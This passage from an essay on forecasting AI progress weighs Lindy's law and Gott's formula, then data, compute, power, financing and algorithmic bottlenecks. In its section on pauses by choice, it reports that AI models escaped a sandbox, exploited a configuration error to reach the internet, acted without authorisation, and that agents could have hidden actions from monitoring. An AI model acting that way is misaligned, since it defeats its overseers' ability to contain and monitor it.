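| 2012, when neural networks began to win at image recognition | 14 | 12.5% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 | 22% |
| April 2024, when Epoch's index sped up | 2.1 | 49% |
| October 2024, when METR's series sped up | 1.6 | 56% |

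Alexander's statement of the rule supports the later dates. He says the median time until a mysterious trend changes shape should equal the time since it last changed. If the acceleration of April 2024 was such a change, the chance of another within two years of his essay was about 49%, rather than his 22%. The next change could be a further acceleration, however. If a slowdown and an acceleration are equally likely, the chance that the next change comes within two years and is a slowdown is about 24%, which is close to his original figure only by coincidence.

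He could reply that by "the trend" he means rapid progress of any kind, which didn't start in 2024. That is reasonable, but it makes "the trend continues" a weaker claim. Progress could slow to half its pace and still be rapid, but most of the dates people have extrapolated from the faster pace would be wrong.

### Caves's objection

In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Carlton Caves (2000) tests Gott's formula on cases where people already know roughly what to expect. In one, a woman is celebrating her 50th birthday. The formula gives her a 1/2 chance of living past 100 and a 1/3 chance of living past 150. In another, a prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes and sees that it has run for 20. The formula gives him a 2/3 chance of at least ten more minutes, although he knows that he has exactly ten.

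A defender of Gott's rule can easily exclude processes with a known expiry, because Gott says that people should prefer statistics on lifespans when they have them and that his formula is most useful when none exist. The philosophers Monton and Kierland therefore think, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, that it is uncharitable to read the rule as universal.

Caves also attacks the derivation, and this objection is harder to answer. Suppose every dog lives exactly 12 years and a town has equal numbers of dogs of every age. Half of them are in the first half of their lives, so a dog chosen at random has a 50% chance of reaching twice its present age, as Gott's formula implies. But a three-year-old dog is certain to reach twice its age, and a nine-year-old is certain not to. The 50% is correct only for someone who doesn't know the dog's age, and Gott's predictions all start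 from a known age.

Caves argues that once forecasters know a process's age, they should take the durations they considered plausible beforehand, rule out those shorter than the age, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. The result matches Gott's formula only if the prior probability of a duration T fell as 1/T². Under that assumption, half of all processes that reach any given age end before doubling it. The chance of ending, per year, is 1 divided by the age, or about 14% a year for a trend that is seven years old. The assumption is appropriate for a process with no typical lifespan, contract length or other identifiable time scale.

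Members of Caves's department owned 24 dogs, six of them over ten years old. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not reach twice its age. Gott declined. In 2008 Caves checked with the owners and found that all six dogs had died, so he would have won every bet (*Predicting future duration from present age*, 2008).

In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) replies that the oldest dogs in a sample are "special by definition" and that the formula should work for all 24 together. He also tested the formula on the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day his *Nature* paper came out. Its 95% range was right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one case undecided.

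These results don't justify the derivation. A snapshot of all current leaders includes people at every stage of their time in office, so the formula should do well on average even if it does badly for leaders at a particular stage. The upper end of each range is also about 1,500 times the lower. For a seven-year-old trend, the 95% range runs from about two months to 273 years. Gott cites a study of 2,256 leaders that gives better support, because time already in power predicted a leader's remaining time better than any other variable did. That is evidence that present age can help predict remaining duration, though the study concerns politicians and not technologies.

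Monton and Kierland defend the rule's central idea without relying on every step of Gott's argument. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and comes across two, one that has been erupting for a few minutes and another that has been erupting for years. Most people would expect the older eruption to continue for longer. The philosopher Elliott Sober disagrees and holds that someone without data should get some before predicting anything. But people sometimes have to decide before they can get data, and then the geyser intuition seems better than refusing to guess. Monton had argued against Gott in Monton and Roush's *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), but by 2005 he thought Gott was mostly right.

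Caves ends up fairly close to this position, calling the rule "your best bet" for someone who can't identify any time scales. With AI, most forecasters can identify some, because they know part of what drives progress. Alexander acknowledges that his 22% ignores this knowledge.

### Adding a little knowledge

Gott's forecasts for Bill Clinton show how much even a little knowledge helps. Clinton had been president for 127 days when the *Nature* paper appeared. Each row of the table gives a 95% range for his remaining time in office.

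| Information used | Shortest (days) | Longest (days) |
|---|---|---|
| His 127 days in office | 3 | 4,953 |
| How long earlier presidents served | 72 | 4,295 |
| The constitution's rules, with past rates of death, resignation and re-election | 226 | 2,796 |

He left after 2,795 days, so all three ranges were correct, but the last is by far the most useful. Its upper end is about 12 times its lower end, compared with about 1,500 times for the range based on age alone. Much of the narrowing came from the two-term limit and the fixed election dates, which are part of the mechanism that ends a presidency.

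Caves suggests a formula for cases where someone knows a time scale but also thinks that survival so far is a good sign:

chance of ending per year = (1/T) × (T/τ)^β

Here T is the age, τ is the known time scale and β is a number from 0 to 1. At β = 0 the time scale has no effect and the formula reduces to Gott's. At β = 1 the chance of ending is the same every year, regardless of age. Caves applied the formula to *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, with a time scale of 60 years, roughly a human lifetime. The chance of another 123 years of publication is 50% at β = 0, 30% at β = 0.5 and 13% at β = 1.

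Someone forecasting AI progress could use the formula in the same way, by specifying a time scale and how strongly it constrains the trend. The results would be only as reliable as the reasons for choosing τ and β.

### People plot trends that have already lasted

Gott's formula assumes that we observe something at a random moment in its lifetime. He doesn't apply it at weddings, because guests come to see a marriage begin. Trends have the opposite problem, because nobody writes about one until it has lasted a while. Suppose nobody would have plotted AI progress until the trend was three years old. The present is then a random moment only within the years after that, so the age to put into the formula is four years instead of seven. The chance that the trend ends within two years rises from 22% to 33%.

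The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* describes the general problem, in which a property of a thing is correlated with someone being there to observe it. For example, if a slow queue takes twice as long as a fast one and people join each equally often, someone queuing at a random moment has a 2/3 chance of being in the slow one. Similarly, someone observing at a random moment is more likely to find a long trend in progress than a short one.

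This objection damages Gott's derivation but not Caves's version of the rule. A forecaster who knows that a trend has lasted seven years already knows that it lasted the first three, so learning that people ignore younger trends adds no information. Ignoring those trends does matter when people estimate how long trends usually last. If they think mainly of famous examples such as Moore's law, they will overestimate persistence, because trends that ended early never became famous.

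### Years, doublings or resources

To use Gott's formula, a forecaster must choose what to count, which need not be time. Even with time, a careless method can make the answer depend on the unit. Laplace's rule of succession, an older rule for predicting from past successes, gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that a run of n successes ends at the next trial. If seven years of AI progress count as one success, the chance of a break in the next seven years is 1/3. If each of those days counts as a separate success, the chance is almost exactly 1/2. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, propose a correction that agrees with Gott's formula when no break has occurred so far.

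A correction like this doesn't help when the choice is between years and some other quantity. METR's doubling time of 196 days for the whole period implies about 13 doublings in seven years. At the 89-day pace since 2024, the next two years would bring about eight more. If progress uses up a fixed stock of something, such as human-written text, and total consumption to date grows fourfold a year, that total will be 16 times its current level in two years.

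| What the forecaster counts | So far | Added in two years | Chance of an end within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 7 | 2 | 22% |
| Doublings of the time horizon | 13 | 8 | 39% |
| Consumption of a fixed stock | 1 | 15 | 94% |

The figure in the last row is appropriate only if progress depends on a fixed stock that developers can't replace and whose size nobody knows. A sceptic could use it to argue that Lindy's law predicts an imminent end, but someone who believes that progress depends on a fixed, irreplaceable stock already has part of a mechanism and can't claim to be treating AI as a black box.

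The trend's survival is also evidence against counting consumption instead of years. METR published the trend in March 2025, when it was about six years old. If we count in years, the chance that it would last one more year was 6/7, or 86%. If we count consumption, which grows fourfold a year, the chance was 25%. The trend did last, which favours counting in years by a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. Starting from the trend's first year would give a ratio of several hundred, but much of that would be misleading, because nobody would now be discussing a trend that had ended in 2021.

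### How much confidence the rule allows

If someone doesn't know what causes AI progress, Lindy's law is a good reason for them not to be confident that the trend is about to end. They would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 14 to raise the probability that it ends within two years from 22% to 80%. The general fact that exponentials end is not strong enough evidence for that.

Lindy's law is even less help in forecasting whether a trend will last until a particular date. A seven-year-old trend has a 64% chance of lasting four more years and a 41% chance of lasting ten more. Anyone who wants to be 90% confident can forecast only about nine months ahead, or less than three months if the trend is dated from April 2024. The rule also gives no growth rate, so a forecaster who says that models will have one-month time horizons by 2028 has to justify the pace separately.

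## Data, chips, power and money as limits

To do better than Lindy's law, a forecaster has to find out which inputs AI progress uses up and how much of each is left. A claim that one of these inputs will run short specifies a bottleneck clearly enough to forecast with if it passes five tests.

1. It names the input, such as human-written text or electricity.
2. It gives reasons to think that developers can't replace that input in time.
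3. It estimates the remaining room, meaning how many times larger the use of the input can become, and so gives a date.
4. It says how much progress will slow once the input runs short.
5. It names a sign that people could see before the slowdown.

The claim that AI will run out of data specifies only an input, so no event in any particular year could refute it. Even if the claim included a date, nobody could check it before then without a warning sign to look for.

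### From room to date

If the use of an input grows by a factor g every year and can grow by a factor R in total, then

years left = log R / log g

The computing power that goes into training a model, or training compute, has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020 for leading language models, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that pace, 1,000-fold room lasts 4.3 years. If the true room is 100-fold or 10,000-fold, the date moves by only 1.4 years. Slower growth makes the same error more costly:

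| Growth in use per year | 1,000-fold room lasts | A tenfold error in the room moves the date by |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 4.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 2.5× | 7.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 1.5× | 17 years | 5.7 years |

A rough estimate of the remaining room for growth is therefore enough to estimate when something growing as fast as training compute will reach a limit. The growth rate needs a more careful estimate, because halving it from 5× to 2.5× delays the limit by more than three years. The formula assumes constant growth until the input runs out. In practice, a scarce input usually gets more expensive before then, which slows growth and makes the input last longer.

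### The forecasts of a data shortage

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that the largest training sets held about 2 trillion words and that training sets were growing by more than 50% a year. They estimated that there were about 9 trillion words of high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers, news, Wikipedia and well-filtered web pages, and that this stock was growing by 4–5% a year. The stock was about 4.5 times the size of the largest training sets, and they expected developers to use it up before 2026. They expected lower-quality text, such as ordinary social media posts, to run out between 2030 and 2050.

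This forecast identified data as the limiting input and estimated how much further its use could grow and when it would reach the limit. It warned that progress might slow unless developers found new data or learned to need less of it, but did not estimate how large the slowdown would be. It listed several possible substitutes without ruling them out.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the usable stock of public human text was 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to have used all of it by about 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. In the original version of the paper, two years earlier, their central estimate for when high-quality text would run out was 2024.

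The 2022 date was too early mainly because its estimate left out text that developers could use. Two findings raised the estimate. Carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and papers, which increased the estimated amount of good text about fivefold. Models could also train on the same text several times without much loss, which increased it another two to five times. Together, these findings multiply the estimate by 10 to 25. If training sets double every year, which is roughly what developers need when training compute grows fourfold a year, the extra text would last another 3.3 to 4.6 years, consistent with the forecast's four-year shift.

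The date also depends on how much text developers use for a model of a given size. They often train a smaller model on more text than is most efficient for training, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. If they use 5 times the most efficient amount of text for a model's size, the text runs out in 2027. At 100 times that amount, it would have run out in 2025.

The revised paper also gives some idea of how large the slowdown would be. Developers who have used all the text can still make their models bigger, and the loss formula from Hoffmann's team can be used to estimate the gain. For 300 trillion tokens, the best model size is about 15 trillion parameters. With the corrected constants, the limited size of such a model adds about 0.0125 to its loss, and the limited data adds about 0.0105. A bigger model can reduce only the 0.0125. Eliminating it completely would improve the model about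 as much as using 80 times more training compute would with unlimited text. Villalobos and colleagues similarly put the possible gain at up to 100-fold, after which progress from this source would level off. On this account, the shortage would slow progress gradually rather than stop it in the year the text runs out.

They also considered other sources of text. Paying people to write would help little. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social media might delay the shortage by a year and a half, but using them would violate people's privacy and probably lead to lawsuits.

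AI-generated text, known as synthetic data, looked more promising. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. Training on such text had reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Villalobos and colleagues still concluded that developers would probably overcome the shortage. One of them, Tamay Besiroglu, sounded more worried in PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out*, saying "There is a serious bottleneck here".

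### Peak data and what followed

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference that pre-training as people knew it would "unquestionably end". Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports his argument that computing power was still growing but data was not, because there is only one internet. He called data "the fossil fuel of AI". Shortly before, he had told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had levelled off. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* treats that remark as very significant because Sutskever had perhaps done more than anyone to promote scaling.

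Sutskever named data as the limiting input in his talk but didn't estimate how much room remained or how large any slowdown would be. He put the peak about four years before the median date by which Villalobos and his co-authors expected the stock of public human text to be fully used. Meta's Llama 3 had one of the largest training sets whose size was public, and its 15 trillion tokens were a twentieth of the stock they estimated. Sutskever may have thought that most of the rest was too low in quality to matter. He expected AI agents and synthetic data to come next, and he didn't predict that AI progress would stop.

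Developers turned to a substitute of this kind, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model produces much of its own training material by attempting solutions, so developers need more problems and checking programs instead of more human text. Progress did not slow, and since the first reasoning models appeared, the top score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen more than twice as fast as the scores of models without reasoning.

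The supply of text is a real limit, because people write new text far more slowly than developers increase their use of it. But developers have probably not reached it yet. Using the whole stock efficiently would take a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP (arithmetic operations). The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26, according to Epoch AI. If training runs grow 5-fold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, they will close this hundredfold gap in 2.9 years, around the middle of 2028. The revised forecast of when the text runs out could therefore still be right.

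The overall measures do not show the slowdown that people inferred from the shortage. Models without reasoning have improved more slowly, which may be a sign of that slowdown. But developers were putting much of their effort into reasoning models, so those gains probably understate what more pre-training could have achieved. Anyone who forecast from the 2022 estimate that progress would stall by 2026 wrongly assumed that developers would find no substitute.

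The substitute works best where a program can check the answer. METR found in November 2026 that models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. A continuing shortage of good training material for such tasks would explain this, though other explanations are possible.

### Epoch's 2024 study of growth to 2030

Training also needs electricity, chips and time. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. At that pace, the largest training runs would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times more than GPT-4's. For each constraint, the study estimated how much of the input one developer could obtain and how large a training run that amount would support.

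| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power spread over several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Not a supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

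A gigawatt can power roughly a million American homes. The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, and the table converts other chips into the number of H100s with the same computing power. Latency is the delay in each training step that extra chips cannot remove. Larger models need more sequential steps, so above some size a training run can't finish in a reasonable time.

The study estimated power by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. The study projected that chips would become four times as efficient, developers would halve the energy per operation by using less precise numbers, and runs would last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Meta's, or around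 6 gigawatts.

The study estimated that AI data centres in the United States could have about 30 gigawatts of power by 2030. The largest company might control a third of that and devote 80% of its share to one training run, which gives 8 gigawatts. That is only slightly more than the 6 gigawatts required, so power was likely to be the first limit, followed by chip production.

The ranges in the table are wide, but they narrow when converted into dates. The two ends of the chip estimate differ by a factor of 50, and growth of fourfold a year would cover that gap in 2.8 years.

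Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP was probably feasible by 2030. It named each input, estimated how far that input could grow and considered substitutes, such as spreading a run over several sites if one site lacked enough power. It did not forecast how much capabilities would slow after 2030, and it left open whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required. A sceptic who predicted a physical limit on training compute before 2030 would need to say which of Epoch's estimates was wrong.

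### Power and chips by late 2026

Training compute has so far grown 5× a year, faster than the 4× the study assumed. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Epoch AI also found that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

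A power shortage would also be easier to foresee than a shortage of the other inputs. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the very large sites that will train models in late 2028 must already be under construction or close to it. If few such sites were being built now, a forecaster would have good reason to expect slower growth in two years.

Chips give more reason to expect a slowdown. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI notes that they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

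If training compute grows 5-fold a year and new chip capacity grows 2.5-fold, the largest runs need twice as large a share of that capacity every year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so their share could still grow three- to fivefold. If the doubling had to come entirely from this growth, it could continue for about two years. Developers can extend that period by moving chips from serving customers to training, or by training for longer.

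Growth in training time also has a limit. The time that developers spend training a leading model has grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020, but runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. Epoch AI calculates that, on current trends, developers will reach nine months by around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, growth in training compute would fall from 5× a year to 5/1.4, or about 3.6×. It would fall to about 2.9× if longer runs have provided a third of the growth, as Epoch estimates they have since 2018. This small bottleneck nearly passes all five tests. The input, date, size and sign are all clear, but developers may be able to compensate by using more chips at once.

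Memory may be limiting chip production. According to the 2024 study, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that connects it to the processor constrained output. By May 2026, memory accounted for nearly two thirds of the component costs of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A shortage would increase memory's share of costs, but so would putting more memory on each chip.

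### Money and lead times

The largest cloud companies made capital investments of $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion the quarter before, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Spending therefore grew 11% in the quarter, or about 50% at an annual rate. Chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year. Multiplying the two gives 2.3-fold growth a year, close to the measured 2.5-fold growth in new chip capacity. A single quarter is weak evidence, but the calculation shows that capacity can't keep growing at this pace unless spending does too.

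It is uncertain whether spending can keep growing. In June 2026 the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. After that, they would need to borrow, raise capital or draw down savings. This would make them more dependent on investors' confidence, but it wouldn't force them to stop. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's building plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

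Customers supply part of the money, but serving them uses chips that could otherwise go to training. The Epoch newsletter reports an informal estimate that the world's capacity to generate tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand is growing about tenfold. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) observed that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even with record investment. A developer short of computing power has to choose between selling what it has and training with it, so training could slow well before electricity or silicon runs out.

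Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (September 2025) gives a more fully specified reason for a slowdown.

1. Larger projects take longer. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, a data centre one to two years, and a new chip factory four to five.
2. On average, each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year between planning a project and using it.
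3. Investors won't risk a trillion dollars in one go. They will pay for one stage, see how much it earns and then decide on the next.
4. The longer each stage takes, the longer they wait, so growth slows.

OpenAI's stock of computing hardware, then worth over $15 billion, had been growing about 2.2× a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

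The forecast specifies a limiting input, a date and the size of the effect, and it discusses ways around the limit. Companies can seek building permits before they have the money, for example, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The five-year delay seems less well supported. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so a delay of about a year for each explains less than two of the five years. The rest depends on how strongly the delays accumulate as investors wait for results. The article is also inconsistent about the delay per tenfold increase, giving it as around a year in most places and eight months in another.

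The growth of OpenAI's computing budget is the obvious sign to watch for the forecast slowdown, and it has not slowed so far. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. OpenAI's plans suggest slightly slower growth after that. It expects its data-centre capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to the low double digits in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* calculates that capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, down from 3-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. This is still very fast, and growth would fall to the forecast rate only if there were further delays.

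### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a shortage of compute would slow capabilities, an estimate most of these forecasts lack. Like Sourbut's account, it treats time horizons as dependent on inputs, but it also explains where better algorithms come from.

1. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms.
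2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute.
3. In the long run, algorithms therefore improve at a rate proportional to the growth in compute for experiments.
4. From 2019 to 2025, compute and horizons both grew at constant rates. Given the earlier steps, this means that each doubling of training compute lengthens horizons by the same factor if the algorithms stay fixed.
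5. It follows that

growth rate of horizons = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant that they estimate from past data. If compute grows half as fast, so do horizons.

They tested the fourth step on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family use the same algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with compute in roughly straight lines, and a single slope for all the lines explained 91% of the variation. Correcting for models with an inefficient balance of size and data raised this to 95%. They don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and the lines flatten a little at the top. They also inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks. The test is evidence that training compute affects horizons, but it can't show whether experiments are what limits progress in algorithms.

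One forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending up to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under this forecast, models reach a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the work falls after the slowdown. If a milestone would have taken m more years at the old pace, and growth drops to a fraction s of that pace, then

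delay = m × (1/s − 1)

| Work left when growth slows, in years at the old pace | Delay if growth halves | Delay if growth falls to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| 6 months | 6 months | 1.5 years |
| 1 year | 1 year | 3 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 6 years |

The forecast for the one-month horizon depends heavily on how much progress comes before 2028. Whitfill and colleagues started from the older trend, in which horizons double every seven months. At METR's faster pace for models since 2024, horizons would reach a working month in February 2027, before compute growth slows, so the slowdown would not delay that milestone. It could still delay harder milestones by years. Someone who expects a compute slowdown in 2028 can therefore also expect very capable AI before then without contradiction.

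The model also assumes that compute is the only thing that limits research on algorithms. In its original paper, since retitled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected compute limits to slow the growth of horizons somewhat, with more investment in algorithms offsetting part of the slowdown. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker allow for a smaller offset, because better algorithms also need more compute in their model. In an appendix they add human researchers to the model, and the main result holds if growth in the number of researchers slows along with growth in compute. They say the result fails if AI systems can take over research and improve algorithms without more compute.

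The speed-up at Anthropic, which METR's researchers did not attribute to compute, counts against the strict version. It suggests that c is not constant, and forecasters who use the model should let c vary. The finding covers only one company and a short period, so it doesn't show that research could keep accelerating if compute stopped growing.

### Pauses by choice

All these estimates assume that developers will use as much computing power as they can get, but OpenAI twice chose not to in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused its most advanced training efforts and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited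 access to the internet. It resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Neither a curve fitted to past time horizons nor a count of chips and gigawatts can predict a decision like this. In Popper's terms, developers' willingness to keep training was one of the conditions the trend depended on, and it was easy to overlook while it lasted.

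The September pause was too short to show up in the data. If horizons double every 89 days, a complete stop of 11 days leaves them about 8% shorter than without the pause, well within METR's margin of error of about a factor of two. Meanwhile, the supply of chips kept growing. The computing power of the TPUs (AI chips designed by Google) that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

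Much longer pauses would matter, but a single pause can delay a milestone by no more than its own length unless it also disrupts later work. A lasting limit on the growth rate has a larger effect. If developers agreed to increase training compute by 2.5× a year instead of 5×, a 1,000-fold increase would take 7.5 years instead of 4.3.

A developer can also finish a model and decide not to release it. Progress would then appear to slow in public measurements even if the company's internal models kept improving. A forecaster who accounts for such decisions has to specify whether the forecast is about the best model that exists or the best one outsiders can test.

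Forecasts of restraint should meet the same standard as forecasts of shortages. Anyone who expects restraint to slow AI has to say which developers will hold back, for how long and what will make them do it. If one company pauses alone, its rivals can take its place and go on raising the best score.

Security incidents are the most obvious warning sign of a pause, since one came before each of OpenAI's. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups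 had not verified this. More pauses are therefore plausible, but two short ones at a single company are too few to estimate how often they will happen or how long they will last.

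## Limits on algorithms and on automated research

A limit on algorithms is the hardest bottleneck to specify, because nobody can list the ideas that researchers haven't had yet. By contrast, forecasters can estimate how many chips factories will deliver and how much text people have written. For algorithms, they can still measure how fast researchers have found useful ideas so far, and work out what researchers need in order to find more.

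### How fast algorithms have improved

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the training compute needed for a fixed result. If one developer needs 9 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a given benchmark score and another needs 3 × 10^24 a year later, algorithms have become three times as efficient. Multiplying this efficiency by the compute a developer uses gives effective compute. A developer with five times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient has 15 times the effective compute.

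*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the most cited estimate, an algorithmic gain in pre-training of about 3× a year, based on models from 2012 to 2023. A later study, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimated 6×. Anson Ho worked on both studies, and in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* he guesses 10× when all stages of training are included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

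*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) reports the highest figures. For each of several scores on a combined benchmark, the author drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The median line implied progress of 16× a year, and a weighted average implied 60×. Individual lines ranged from 2× to 30,000×, and some rested on only two or three models. A commenter suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training had produced the result. The author removed both, which lowered the average to 44× and left the median at 16×, and the commenter withdrew the objection.

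The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. MIRI's figures are for catching up with a result someone has already achieved. Once a strong model exists, developers can train a small one on its outputs, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. This gain of more than thirtyfold doesn't help anyone build a model stronger than the original. The 60× figure is therefore useful for predicting how quickly capabilities will spread to smaller developers, but misleading as a forecast of the best models.

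The lower estimates have problems too. The 3× figure leaves out post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. It also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, and Epoch AI reports an argument that true growth could therefore be up to nine times slower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that agree that compute requirements halve every six to eight months, which is roughly 3× to 4× a year. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because one source is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive and another is based on the prices of open models instead of training compute.

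Forecasts of how a chip shortage would affect progress depend on which estimate of algorithmic improvement is used. If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3×, algorithms supply 41% of the doublings in effective compute. If they improve 10×, they supply 59%. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow at about two fifths of its old pace in the first case and three fifths in the second.

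### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give reasons to doubt that they would. The 3× estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000× from 2012 to 2023. To find the source of this gain, they trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Together the innovations produced a 7.9× gain, less than the 21.7× predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested still left the total below 100×.

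They then compared designs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending both designs' curves to the compute of a typical leading model in 2023 gives the transformer an advantage of 352×. The change from Kaplan's balance of model size and data to Hoffmann's contributes a further factor of 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to roughly 3,360×, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the doublings in that total.

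On this account, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas came from two old ones, whose benefits grew as developers used more compute. The measured rate of progress also depends on the model chosen for comparison. Mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token, are about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. As developers make such models larger, their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at 2×. A forecaster could therefore keep measuring exponential progress in algorithms after researchers had stopped finding anything new.

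The extrapolation goes far beyond the scaling experiments, whose largest transformers had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the 2023 level. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for changes of this kind and judged them negligible, though its data came from past models rather than controlled experiments. Gundlach and colleagues also leave a gap of 6.5× unexplained, and their analysis ends before reasoning models. Better training data may explain some of the gap. Ho points out that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. In Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, the gain with data and model size both held fixed is only about 1.6× a year.

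There is also another way to read the dependence on scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

In one model, A stands for the quality of algorithms and T for training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100, and raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T rises as well. There is evidence that past algorithms favoured large scales, but researchers may have found such algorithms because compute was growing, which gave them little reason to look for methods that make ever better use of a fixed amount. If compute stopped growing, they might start looking for such methods, and the past pattern would be a poor guide to what they would find.

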